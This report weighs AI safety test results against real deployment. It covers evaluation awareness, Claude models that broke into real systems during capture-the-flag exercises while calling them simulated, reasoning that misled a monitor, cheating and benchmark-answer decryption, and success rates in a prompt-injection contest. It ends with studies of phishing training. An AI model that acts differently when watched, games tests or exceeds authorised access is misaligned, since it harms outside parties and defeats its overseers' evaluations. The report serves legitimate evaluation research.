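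The score, known as AUROC, is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. A score of 0.83 doesn't mean the model classified 83 percent of the transcripts correctly.

Needham and colleagues chose five questions that worked well on GPT-4.1 and put them to every model. Li and colleagues found that questions that work well on one model can do little better than chance on another. They wrote or adapted 20 questions, such as whether a slightly wrong answer would harm anyone in the real world. They had 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and used a fifth of them to choose up to five questions for each model. Scores for 12 models ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the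 newest model scored higher than the company's older ones.

The source of the real transcripts can distort these scores. Every judging model rated conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. If a tester took most of the real conversations from Claude, the task would be easier and the judging model would seem better at telling real use from tests. Li and colleagues found that which model wrote a transcript explained about 11 percent of the variation in the ratings, when it should have explained none.

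These experiments resemble handing an employee a pile of emails and asking which are tests. A good score shows that the emails contain clues and that the employee can use them, but during a working day the same person might never think to ask whether an email is a test. Li and colleagues therefore treat their scores as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted, provided that the models answer honestly.

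### How often models suspect a test unprompted

Evaluators can measure unprompted suspicion by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. The AI evaluation company Apollo Research found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in a test in up to a third of runs in one set of evaluations. Li and colleagues, who cite this result, point out that such counts are a lower limit on how often models suspect a test. Models that don't write out their reasoning mention tests less than 1 percent of the time, but this doesn't show that they are unaware. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 also did not always state its awareness.

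Anthropic left the full results of one set of tests out of its system card for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model often stated that the scenarios were tests, according to a passage quoted by the software developer Willison (2025). The set covered extreme behaviour such as blackmail and consisted of many variations on three stories, so Anthropic assumed that the model recognised the other variations as tests too, even when it didn't say so.

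For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic measured test awareness without relying on the model's own words. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript from an automated audit of its behaviour. A judge then scored from 1 to 10 how strongly the model treated the situation as a test. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal evidence linked this awareness to a specific choice the model had made.

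According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, 43 percent of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached that level, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The two organisations used different tests, and Anthropic's measure is stricter, since a model can consider the possibility of a test without letting it affect a choice.

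Anthropic's figure comes closest to what the formula requires, but it relies on a judge's opinion that awareness shaped a choice, without a second run in which the model was unaware. As cheema points out, Anthropic also gives little or no indication of whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The audit therefore helps to estimate $a$ but not $g - c$.

### Real systems taken for part of an exercise

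On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests of the models' hacking ability. In September it added a fourth incident, from January, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. All four involved capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must find secret information on a fictional company's computers. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

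These show what can happen when a model treats a real situation as a test, though they were not red-team attacks on the models.

| Model | What it did | How it described the real systems |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software, which 15 outside machines installed | Simulated |
| Internal research model | Broke into outside accounts, then stopped | A copy of the internet, until it realised that they were real |
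| Claude Opus 4.7 | Downloaded user data from a company with nearly the same name as the fictional target | Real, but part of the exercise |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into an outside machine after trying and failing to abort an impossible task | Part of the exercise |

All four models treated real systems as fair targets, but only two argued that the world around them was simulated. Anthropic considers the Mythos 5 case the most serious. Its researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident separately, and the copies judged 79 percent of the evidence to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly labelled the evidence as real in only about 1 percent of its steps. When security companies' scanners installed its software, it treated them as actors in the exercise.

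The researchers also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether it might be affecting real systems. Just after it committed to its plan, its answers acknowledged that possibility almost nine times in ten. By the time it published the software, they almost never did, although the evidence that the systems were real had grown. The model's reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's automated monitors, which flagged about 50 percent of the actions without access to the reasoning and about 1 percent with it.

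In July, Anthropic said that the models appeared to attack real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. By September, it thought it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they wrote. A model may write that everything is simulated because it has concluded that, or because that conclusion lets it continue with the task.

### Whether a stated belief drives behaviour

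That uncertainty supports an objection to the concern about test recognition. A model that writes "this may be a test" might act exactly as it would have otherwise, in which case the suspicion does not affect the measured failure rate.

Anthropic's experiments on the Mythos 5 transcript provide some of the best evidence for the objection. The researchers returned to the point where the model was about to commit to its plan, edited the evidence it saw and let it continue. Adding clues that the system was real raised the share of runs in which the model said the system might be real from about 11 to 88 percent. The model still went ahead with its plan in about 45 percent of runs, about as often as before.

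The model behaved differently when a blunter line was added, stating that the system was on the public internet and not a simulation. It never published the software by the original route, though in 22 percent of those runs it looked for a simulated way to do so instead. This model's beliefs about a test can therefore affect what it does, but a statement that a system might be real is a poor sign that its behaviour will change.

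Whether Opus 4.7 continued to engage with the target depended mainly on permission. When Anthropic inserted a record showing that the target was an established business, the share of runs in which the model continued fell only from 69 to 67 percent. A banner on the target's system saying that access was not permitted cut the share to 23 percent, and most of the remaining engagement was harmless reading of data. A direct note from the operator cut the share to zero.

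Other experiments show that recognising a test can change behaviour a good deal. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (November 2026), peralice gave two Claude models a task that tempted them to cheat by taking a shortcut. In some runs, peralice told the models in an opening line that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour.

| Model | Cheated without the line | Cheated with the line |
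|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

For Fable 5.1, the objection looks about right, at least on this task. If Fable 5.2 always recognised the test, the measured rate would be 7 percent, compared with 34 percent without the added line. If it recognised half the tests, the average would be 20.5 percent. The effect of recognition could be larger, because Fable 5.2 may have suspected a test in some of the runs without the line.

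The evidence is thin, and peralice calls it very tentative. It comes from a single task, chosen because an earlier experiment suggested that this line would be revealing. The line may also have reminded the model to behave well rather than changed what it believed. But peralice found another sign that Fable 5.2 treats obvious traps differently. Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as Opus 5.5 across a set of such traps, but it did cheat on an ordinary programming task with a flawed scoring system.

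Some researchers change a model's internal activity instead of its instructions. They identify a pattern associated with test recognition, then strengthen or suppress it while the model works. Li and colleagues cite studies by Abdelnabi and Salem, by Hua and colleagues and by Anthropic in which this changed safety-relevant behaviour. This method avoids the problem that an added line can also act as an instruction, but altering the pattern may affect more than the model's belief that it is being tested.

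### When recognition makes the result look worse

Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. Anthropic built a simulated version of the capture-the-flag exercise that could only be solved by going outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, Opus 5 in 31 percent and Mythos 5.1 in 33 percent. In every harmful run, the model's reasoning treated the situation as fake in some way. In about a quarter of Mythos 5's harmful runs, its reasoning treated the computers as real but the people as bots or actors.

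The models were right, since Anthropic had built the environment and another model had written the human messages. If Opus 5 would have held back in front of real people, its failure rate with them is lower than 31 percent. But Mythos 5 had also called real systems fake, so the same explanation is much less reassuring for that model. Anthropic also cautions that its automated tester tried to provoke harmful behaviour, which probably made all three rates higher than a fixed test would have.

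Recognising a test can also inflate a target's ability score. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases where the model worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers. BrowseComp is supposed to measure how well models find obscure facts on the web, so the decrypted answers were not evidence of that skill.

Better test results can be hard to interpret. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a separate UK AI Security Institute test, with deliberate internet access, in which Mythos 5 took actions beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, some of them affecting real people. Newer models behaved better in later tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether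 this was due to better training or awareness of the evaluation. Either would lower the failure rate, but only better training would make the models safer in real use.

### What evidence would settle the question

Researchers can't determine whether suspicion changes a model's failure rate just by comparing runs in which it voices suspicion with runs in which it doesn't. The scenarios that look most artificial may also be the most tempting or the most extreme, so the failure rates could differ for reasons unrelated to suspicion.

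A better experiment would keep the task fixed and randomly vary only the clues about whether it is real. It would also need to check separately that the clues changed the model's belief. Otherwise, an unchanged failure rate could mean either that belief doesn't matter or that the clues didn't change it. The clues should also avoid hinting at how to behave, as peralice's line may have done. Repeating this across many tasks would give estimates of $c$ and of something close to $g$.

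The experiments by peralice and Anthropic measured cheating and unauthorised hacking by models pursuing their own tasks. To learn how recognising a test affects red-teaming results, researchers would have to count successful jailbreaks and prompt injections. A model that suspects a test might be more wary of hidden instructions, or it might follow them because it thinks nothing real is at stake, so it is uncertain even whether red-teaming would understate or overstate real vulnerability.

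Discarding the runs in which the model voices suspicion isn't an adequate substitute. If a model voices suspicion in 19 runs out of 20, a test of 1,000 runs leaves only 50. By the rule of three, seeing no failures in those 50 would rule out only failure rates above about 6 percent. The model may also have recognised some of those 50 as tests without saying so.

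## How test results compare with real attacks

A test has predictive validity if its results predict a separate outcome the tester cares about, usually one measured later. A phishing test has it if the people or companies that click most on simulated emails are also the ones criminals compromise most often. For an AI model, testers can check this by comparing failure rates before release with failure rates in use.

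A phishing test can rank departments correctly but misjudge how often their staff fall for real attacks. Suppose three departments of equal size click on 10, 20 and 30 percent of simulated phishing emails but on only 1, 2 and 3 percent of real ones. The test overstates the click rates tenfold but still shows which department most needs help. If the real rates were instead 30, 20 and 10 percent, the test would get the company's average exactly right, but a manager who relied on it would send help to the safest department.

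A customer choosing between two models mostly needs to know which one fails less often. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how often it would fail in real attacks, because even the safest model on the market may fail too often. A constant error in the test results is easy to correct. If tests always overstated the real failure rate tenfold, developers could divide by ten. So it matters a lot how much the ratio of test to real failure rates varies.

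### Phishing scores and infected computers

*Replication* (Canfield, Davis and colleagues, 2017) compared how well people detected phishing in a test with records from their home computers. The participants belonged to the Security Behavior Observatory, a long-running study whose members let researchers log the websites they visit and the programs they install. In the test, they played an office worker and judged 38 emails, half of them phishing. Their scores were unrelated to the presence of malicious software, files or web addresses on their computers.

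*Better Beware* (Canfield, Fischhoff and Davis, 2019) analysed the same 98 people further, and its figures show that the null result proves little. Of the 93 people in the comparison, 84 had at least one malicious file, so even a perfect measure of vulnerability would have had only nine clean computers to identify. The researchers couldn't use the number of malicious files instead, because bugs in the monitoring software made the counts unreliable. Many of the files may also have had nothing to do with email. People who had installed more software were more likely to have malicious files, so someone who spots every phishing email could still infect their computer with a bad download.

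One measure did show a weak relationship. People whose confidence better predicted whether they were right were less likely to have malicious files. The correlation was 0.27, so the measure accounted for about 7 percent of the variation. The researchers compared several measures with several outcomes, so this result could be a coincidence.

The participants also knew they were looking for phishing, unlike an employee who receives a simulated email during a working day. A clear result would have shown how well people detect phishing when asked, but would have been only indirect evidence about click rates.

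### Real incidents as the outcome

Kweon and colleagues (2021), in *The Utility of Information Security Training and Education on Cybersecurity Incidents*, studied real incidents at 7,089 organisations in Korea. Organisations that spent more time on security training had fewer incidents.

This is evidence about security training in general, not simulated phishing, and nobody assigned the training at random. Organisations that train their staff more may also buy better filters, which would make training look more useful than it is. Training would look less useful than it is if organisations start it because of a recent break-in, or if well-trained staff notice incidents that others miss. Even without these biases, a company couldn't use the comparison to learn whether its click rate predicts its incidents.

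The randomised trials of phishing training by Caputo and colleagues, Lain and colleagues, Ho and colleagues, and Rozema and Davis measured only responses to simulated emails, not real compromises.

A trial that counted compromises would have to be very large. If criminals compromise one employee in 1,000 each year and training cuts that by a fifth, a one-year trial would need about 350,000 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. Even if training halved the rate, the trial would need about 47,000 people in each group, more than twice the number in the whole UC San Diego Health study.

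A study that started from compromised accounts would be much cheaper. A security team could match each employee whose account criminals had taken over with several colleagues in similar jobs, then compare their earlier phishing test results. This would show whether people who fail tests are at greater risk, though not whether training works. A few hundred compromises, pooled from several large companies, might be enough.

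### Emails the filter would have stopped

There is no direct evidence, but the known differences between tests and real attacks may suggest whether tests overstate or understate real vulnerability. The most obvious difference is the mail filter. UC San Diego Health let its simulated emails bypass the filter that real phishing has to get through.

Let $b_i$ be the share of attacks of type $i$ that the filter blocks. Then the share of all phishing emails sent to the company that gets a click is

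$$R_{\text{sent}} = \sum_i p_i (1-b_i) f_i$$

and the share of phishing emails that gets a click after reaching an inbox is

$$R_{\text{inbox}} = \frac{\sum_i p_i (1-b_i) f_i}{\sum_i p_i (1-b_i)}$$

In the invented company, 90 percent of the attackers' emails are parcel notices, which 2 percent of staff click on, and 10 percent are holiday notes, which 30 percent click on. Suppose the filter blocks 99 percent of the parcel notices but only half of the holiday notes. Of 1,000 emails sent, 9 parcel notices and 50 holiday notes reach an inbox, and staff click on about 15 of them.

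| Quantity | Click rate |
|---|---|
| All phishing that criminals send | 1.5% |
| A test that copies the criminals' mix but skips the filter | 4.8% |
| Phishing that reaches an inbox | 25.7% |

The test overstates the company's failure rate about threefold and understates the staff's failure rate on the phishing they see about fivefold. If the test otherwise matches the real attacks, it will always overstate the company's rate, because a filter can only remove clicks. Whether it understates the staff's rate depends on what the filter removes. The filter probably catches mostly crude emails that few people would have clicked on anyway, which would make the emails that get through harder to spot than the ones in the test.

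A red team that attacks a model without the filters its developer uses in deployment faces the same choice of denominator.

### When attacks are rare

Canfield and colleagues used phishing for half the emails in their test, but they put the real share at less than 1 percent. This matters because people are worse at detecting things they rarely see.

In a laboratory experiment, each participant handled 300 emails in a simulated clerical job. Attacks made up 1, 5 or 20 percent of the emails, or 3, 15 or 60 per person. An individual attack was significantly more likely to succeed at the 1 percent rate. Accuracy fell logarithmically as attacks became rarer, so each halving of the attack rate reduced accuracy by about the same amount. A better filter makes phishing rarer, so it may also make the phishing emails that get through more dangerous.

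The share of training emails that are phishing may matter too. Singh, Aggarwal and colleagues (2019) trained participants on sets of emails that were 25, 50 or 75 percent phishing, and tested everyone before and after on sets that were 20 percent phishing. In *Cognitive elements of learning and discriminability in anti-phishing training*, which covers later laboratory experiments, Singh, Aggarwal and colleagues (2023) found that more frequent phishing during training made participants better at telling phishing from genuine email (sensitivity). It also affected how ready they were to call any email phishing (response bias). Someone who has just seen dozens of phishing emails may do well on a test simply by suspecting everything.

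Laboratory tests in which many of the emails are phishing therefore probably understate how often people fall for phishing at work. A monthly simulated email, like those at UC San Diego Health, largely avoids this problem because it arrives among ordinary emails and is about as unexpected as a real attack.

Applying the result to AI models without evidence would be a mistake. A person's attention drifts when nothing happens for weeks, but the time since the last attack makes no difference to a model that keeps no memory between sessions. The rarity of attacks could still matter within one long task, where an agent reads hundreds of harmless pages before a malicious one.

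### Attackers who choose their method

Real attackers also adapt and can concentrate on whatever works best. A fixed set of lures or prompts can't reproduce this, so it understates the danger in this respect. But a red team that uses only its best attacks overstates the average danger, because many real attackers are less skilled or make less effort.

Some of these biases make the test rate too high and others make it too low, and nobody has measured them well enough for a company to calculate the net effect. The alternative is to compare the test rate directly with the real one. That is difficult for phishing because a company doesn't see every real attack, but an AI developer has records of much of what its models do.

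### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has made such a comparison. Three of its researchers published an early version of the method in December 2025. In June 2026, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested it on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from the GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 deployments (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*).

The method works as follows:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
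2. Have the new, unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Have another model judge whether each reply falls into any of 20 categories of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or lying about the use of a tool.
4. After the release, apply the same judge to the new model's real replies and compare the rates.

Copying what users ask instead of guessing it brings the test shares $q_i$ in the weighted sum close to the real shares $p_i$.

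Williams and colleagues compared the method with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a set of real user prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Like a red team's attacks, these prompts were chosen because they tend to cause failures, but no attacker adapts them to the new model. The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4.

| Unwanted content | Challenging Prompts | Replayed conversations | Real use |
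|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 0.0365% | 0.0634% |
| Graphic violence | 16.9% | 0.0115% | 0.0137% |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 0.0921% | 0.1102% |
| Hate | 5.7% | 0.0251% | 0.0390% |
| Help with non-violent crime | 0.0% | 0.0120% | 0.0114% |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 0.0013% | 0.0046% |

The model's failure rate on the Challenging Prompts was about 60 times its rate in real use for sexual content and over 1,200 times for graphic violence, so no single factor would convert one rate into the other. The prompts produced no failures for extremism or non-violent crime, although the model failed in both categories in real use.

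The Challenging Prompts did not reliably predict whether a new model would be safer than the last. Across three releases, the real rate of a type of unwanted content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The Challenging Prompts correctly predicted the direction in 7 of these, and the replayed conversations did so in 12. Three of the Challenging Prompts' six misses concerned extremism. Its rate on the Challenging Prompts was 0.0 percent for every model, while its real rate per 100,000 replies went from 0.1 to 2.0, then to 0.8 and 4.6.

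Instead of taking failure rates on difficult prompts literally, a developer could use data from past releases to learn how each test rate relates to the real one. Williams and colleagues tried this, fitting a separate conversion for each type of content to data from three earlier models. For harassment, the conversion predicted 47.6 failures per 100,000 replies, which was closer to the real figure of 63.4 than the 36.5 predicted by replaying conversations. For non-violent crime, it predicted only 0.7, compared with a real rate of 11.4. Replaying conversations gave the closer prediction for six of the nine types. A fit to three points is fragile, and only a developer with records of real use can make one.

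### How far to trust the forecasts

Across all three forecast releases and 20 categories, the rates from replayed conversations had a correlation of 0.91 with the real rates on a logarithmic scale, and most were within a factor of two to five of them. But for GPT-5.4, simply assuming that each rate would match the previous model's worked about as well. Replaying conversations came closer for 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse.

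Many of the rates had hardly changed between the two models, which favours the simple forecast. Replaying conversations was more accurate for 8 of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. A developer most needs a forecast when rates change this much, but 11 categories is a small sample.

The least accurate prediction was for what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find out why, they had GPT-5.4 replay conversations from its own deployment, which should have removed any errors caused by changes in what users asked. Most of the large errors remained, so the main cause was differences between the replay system and the live one. The researchers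 estimate that without those differences, the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5.

The forecasts were not a pure test of prediction. The researchers registered a first set before GPT-5.4's release, then improved the replay system and registered new forecasts before looking at the results. They later corrected two errors in the figures for the rival forecasts, and both corrections made the replay method look less impressive.

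The same judge scored the replayed and the real replies, so any tendency to flag harmless answers would raise both rates. Close agreement is therefore good evidence that the replayed conversations resemble real use, but weaker evidence that either rate is correct. GPT-5.2 classified about 5 percent of both replayed and real conversations as tests, so test recognition probably made little difference.

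The failure rate in real use isn't fixed either. For the typical category, it varied more from week to week with the same model than between one model and the next, although OpenAI also changed its system prompts during those weeks. A test result that matches the real rate one week could therefore be wrong the next.

### From failures per reply to failures per attack

Williams and colleagues counted failures among all replies, most of which presumably involved no attack. Their rates are related to an attack success rate by

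$$\text{failures per reply} = \text{attacks per reply} \times \text{attack success rate}$$

if only attacks cause failures. If one message in 10,000 is an attack and 10 percent of attacks succeed, the model fails once in 100,000 replies. If half the attackers then lose interest, the failure rate in use halves, even though the model is just as easy to attack as before.

To compare a red team's success rate with that of real attacks, a developer would have to find the attacks in its traffic and judge how many succeeded. Finding them is hard because a successful attack may look like an ordinary request, though crude attempts that the model refuses are easy to recognise. If the developer misses a larger share of the successful attacks than of the failed ones, it will underestimate the real success rate.

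Replaying old attacks on a new model is also likely to understate how often future attacks will succeed, because attackers change their methods to exploit the new model's weaknesses. Ordinary users don't change their requests in this way, which helps to explain why conversations with GPT-5.2 could stand in for conversations with GPT-5.4.

The method cannot yet measure rare disasters. Williams and colleagues point out that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a sample of 1 million. Researchers such as Jones and colleagues try to forecast such failures by extrapolating from the riskiest queries.

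Agents present a more practical obstacle. A coding agent may use its tools hundreds of times in one task, and each use can change files or send messages, so replaying the task on live systems could cause the harm the developer wants to prevent. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model simulate the tools' responses for about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. A judge based on GPT-5.4 then tried to pick the real session from a pair. When the simulator had no help, the judge mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6 percent of the time. When the simulator had a copy of the code, records of past tool responses and read-only access to network services, the figure rose to 49.5 percent, about what random guessing would give.

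Simulated sessions can look real to a model, but that doesn't mean they produce the right failure rate. In a separate check, GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions and misbehaved at rates similar to the real ones. These sessions came from OpenAI employees, who had no reason to attack the agent.

### Predictions from public data

Outside researchers don't have access to a developer's private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried the same method with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users had agreed to share. They replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with five OpenAI models and compared the results with failure rates in ChatGPT.

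For the three models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, the predictions were off by a factor of less than three on average, which is surprisingly good for conversations two to three years out of date. The predicted rankings were less reliable. Sheahan and Carroll ranked the five models within each category by their WildChat rates and by their real rates, and the average rank correlation was 0.57, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. In Williams and colleagues' related analysis, predictions from WildChat about which of two models would do better were correct 63.9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

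A test can estimate failure rates fairly closely and still often rank two similar models wrongly. If one model fails 10 times in 100,000 replies and another fails 12 times, an error of a factor of two in either estimate barely affects a judgement of how dangerous they are, but it can easily reverse their order.

For the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents' work, such as claiming to have finished a task, the prediction errors were about 37 times as large as for the other categories. WildChat consists mainly of short chats, two thirds of them with no more than two messages from the user, so it contains few situations in which an agent could go wrong in these ways. Public chats may therefore be a poor basis for predicting how often browser agents will follow injected instructions.

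Sheahan and Carroll also compared their ranking of models from several companies with the ranking from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes scenarios. The two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of 55 pairs of models. Because both come from tests, their agreement doesn't show that either predicts serious failures in use. Sheahan and Carroll suspect that Petri's overall scores may largely reflect common, minor faults.

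### Two thousand motivated attackers

Competitions attract many determined attackers, who are rare in real conversations, but the participants are less like real users. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long public contest that the security firm Gray Swan ran in March and April 2025, with a prize fund of $171,800. Almost 2,000 people attacked agents running on 22 leading models in 44 simulated situations, including one in which the attacker tried to obtain another patient's medical records.

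The results depend heavily on the unit of counting.

| Unit | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Single attempts | About 3.4% (over 62,000 of 1.8 million) |
| User sessions, direct attacks in the chat | 5.7% |
| User sessions, instructions hidden in other material | 27.1% |
| All user sessions | 12.7% |
| Types of harmful behaviour that attackers got from each model | 100% |

Judging by the overall session rate of 12.7 percent, about a third of the sessions used hidden instructions. That share reflects the contest's tasks and the participants' choices. The 27.1 percent figure is more relevant to an agent that reads web pages all day for an honest user.

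In some ways these attackers were more realistic than a fixed list of prompts. They wanted to win, they learned from each attempt, and there were enough of them to try many methods. But they had advantages that criminals lack. They got immediate feedback, could keep trying without fear of arrest, and won prizes for the speed and number of their successes instead of having to turn a break-in into money. The contest probably overstates how often a typical real attack succeeds, though it may understate what a well-funded group could do with months to study one target. The researchers did not compare the results with real attacks, so they can't show how large either error is.

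The ranking of the models may overstate how vulnerable OpenAI's o3 is compared with models that joined earlier, because participants had already had time to practise when o3 was added.

Some evidence suggests that the results extend beyond the contest. The organisers selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them on 19 models, including two that had not taken part, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini. A single attempt produced between 20 and 60 percent of the harmful behaviours, depending on the model, and ten attempts produced nearly all of them on most models. The two new models were vulnerable too. The contest had therefore found weaknesses that models share, though attacks selected because they had worked would be expected to succeed often. A model's general ability was a poor predictor of its resistance, so developers can't assume, without testing, that a more capable model will be safer.

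### Failures that come to light late

Comparing tests with reality also depends on someone noticing the real failures. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* listed four kinds of unintended action by Claude models. In one, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. In another, it got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. No attacker was involved, so these cases can't be used to check an attack success rate, and Anthropic considers their real-world impact minimal.

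A count of real failures is provisional because some may not have been found or disclosed yet. Anthropic describes the failures it has reported as the cases it has identified to date, and it did not disclose the January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 until September.

Until undiscovered failures come to light, the failure rate recorded in real use is too low, and a test that predicted a higher rate seems to have overestimated it. Companies that compare click rates with known compromises have the same problem, since criminals can use a stolen password for a long time before its owner finds out.

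## Whether training after a failed phishing test reduces later clicks

### The teachable moment

People tend to ignore advice about phishing when nothing has gone wrong, but someone who has just failed a simulated test has a reason to listen. The developers of embedded training call this the teachable moment. Ho and colleagues trace the idea to two principles from research on learning: people learn from making a real decision, and they learn more when feedback is immediate.

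Kumaraguru and colleagues built an early system of this kind, called PhishGuru. As Virus Bulletin's *Anti-phishing landing page* (2009) describes it, users find an email in their inbox urging them to log in to a website. If they click, they see a comic strip that explains what phishing is, how easily criminals can do it and how to avoid falling for it.

The early results were good. Slides from the CyLab Usable Privacy and Security Laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University report that people trained this way made better decisions than people who received ordinary security notices, and still did well a week later. They didn't become more suspicious of genuine emails, which matters because anyone can avoid phishing by never clicking on anything. At a Portuguese internet provider, people did significantly better two days after the training email, with no significant change by day seven. In *School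 of Phish*, Kumaraguru, Cranshaw and colleagues (2009) followed 515 people and found that they retained what they had learned for at least 28 days.

Ho and colleagues see two weaknesses in the early research. Much of it took place in laboratories, with volunteers who had set time aside to learn. In one such study, volunteers spent 15 minutes on the training, far longer than most employees would. Some of the field studies, including the Portuguese one, compared people's results before and after training without a true control group.

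### Falling click rates without a control group

Many things besides training can make a click rate fall, and their effects are hard to separate afterwards. Tóth and colleagues, for example, studied a programme at 20 companies in which anyone who failed a test received an email explaining the clues they had missed and had to finish a short course before going back to normal work. In January 2024, before the compulsory training started, 8.5 percent of the simulated emails succeeded. The rate fell to 2.8 percent in August and averaged 4.2 percent in the last three months of the year, about half the January figure.

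Everyone who failed a test at these companies received training, so we can't tell how much of the fall came from it. The low point in August coincided with a compulsory holiday period, when many people weren't reading their email. The baseline comes from January alone, and success rates for the 31 email templates ranged from 0 to 36 percent, so it depends heavily on which templates went out that month.

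The workforce changed too. During hiring periods, new employees made up less than 10 percent of staff but about 25 percent of the failures, so they were roughly three times as likely to fail as longer-serving colleagues. Their colleagues' additional training could explain the difference, but so could new employees not yet knowing what a genuine message from HR looks like. The new employees had also had some training already, since they had to pass a compulsory online security course to get access to the companies' systems.

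Tóth and colleagues also conclude that people who failed a test and took the course were 70 percent less likely to fail again. They base this on about 70 percent of those who failed once never failing a second time, which is a different claim. When failures are rare, most people who fail once won't fail again, whether or not they learn anything. The overall failure rate was 5.1 percent, and each employee received about ten emails. If everyone had a 5.1 percent chance of failing each test, regardless of training, 41 percent of employees would fail at least once and 32 percent exactly once. So 78 percent of those who failed would fail only once.

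The actual share was lower than that, probably because some employees are much more prone to clicking than others. This result is no evidence that the course helped, though it doesn't show that the course did harm.

Hillman, Harel and Toch (2023), in *Evaluating Organizational Phishing Awareness Training on an Enterprise Scale*, reported an even steeper fall at an Israeli financial institution with nearly 5,000 employees. The click rate dropped from 25 percent in July 2021 to 13 percent in October and 7 percent in January 2022. Over the same period, the share of employees who reported the email rose from 8 to 18 percent.

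The July and January emails were different. In July, about two thirds of them addressed the recipient by name and concerned something of personal interest, such as a holiday gift, and 32 percent of the people who received one clicked. The others were general notices about COVID-19, and 10 percent of their recipients clicked. In January, only 36 percent of the emails were personalised. With January's mix, the July click rate would have been about 18 percent instead of 25, so the change in mix accounts for roughly 7 of the 18 points by which the rate fell. The emails' content may also explain some of the other 11 points, because a catalogue of gifts is probably more tempting than a notice about renewing a COVID-19 pass.

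Hillman and colleagues ran an experiment within this programme, but it tested when and how to train people, not whether to train them. Before the October test, three branches with 76 employees in total received written advice 2, 7 or 14 days ahead, and everyone else at least 60 days ahead. The timing made no significant difference. At a click rate of 13 percent, the roughly 25 people given each timing would produce about three clicks, so the experiment could have detected only a very large effect.

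A control group deals with all these problems together. Untrained employees receive the same emails in the same months, take the same holidays, and join and leave at the same rate as trained employees, so any difference between the two groups must come from the training or from chance. Researchers can instead try to correct for the other influences statistically. According to Ho and colleagues, Siadati and colleagues did this with data on 19,000 employees and 26 lures, and concluded that training helped. But this only removes the influences that the researchers have measured. Tóth and colleagues had already divided their participants into 30 random groups, and could have created a control group by exempting a few of those groups from training for the year.

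### The trial at UC San Diego Health

Ho and colleagues' study is the largest randomised trial of embedded training among those discussed here. The hospital randomly divided its staff into a control group and four training groups, each of about 3,950 people. After a click, the training groups saw different pages:

- a standard page of tips (generic static)
- a standard example email with questions about its warning signs (generic interactive)
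- a page of tips about the email they had just fallen for, with its warning signs in red (contextual static)
- questions about the email they had just fallen for (contextual interactive)

The hospital also randomly split each group across the four tracks, which received the emails in different orders, so every email went to people in the control group and in each training group.

The researchers estimated the effect of training with a statistical model that adjusted for the lure, the month, the track and how often each person had failed before. Training cut the odds of clicking by 9.5 percent (odds ratio 0.905, 95 percent confidence interval 0.863 to 0.950). The odds are the probability of clicking divided by the probability of not clicking. Chance alone would very rarely produce an effect this large.

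To see what this means for the click rate, start from the control group's average over the ten lures, which was 13.8 percent:

$$\frac{0.138}{0.862} = 0.160, \qquad 0.160 \times 0.905 = 0.145, \qquad \frac{0.145}{1.145} = 0.127$$

Training would lower the rate from 13.8 to 12.7 percent, a drop of 1.1 percentage points. The confidence interval corresponds to a drop of 0.6 to 1.7 points.

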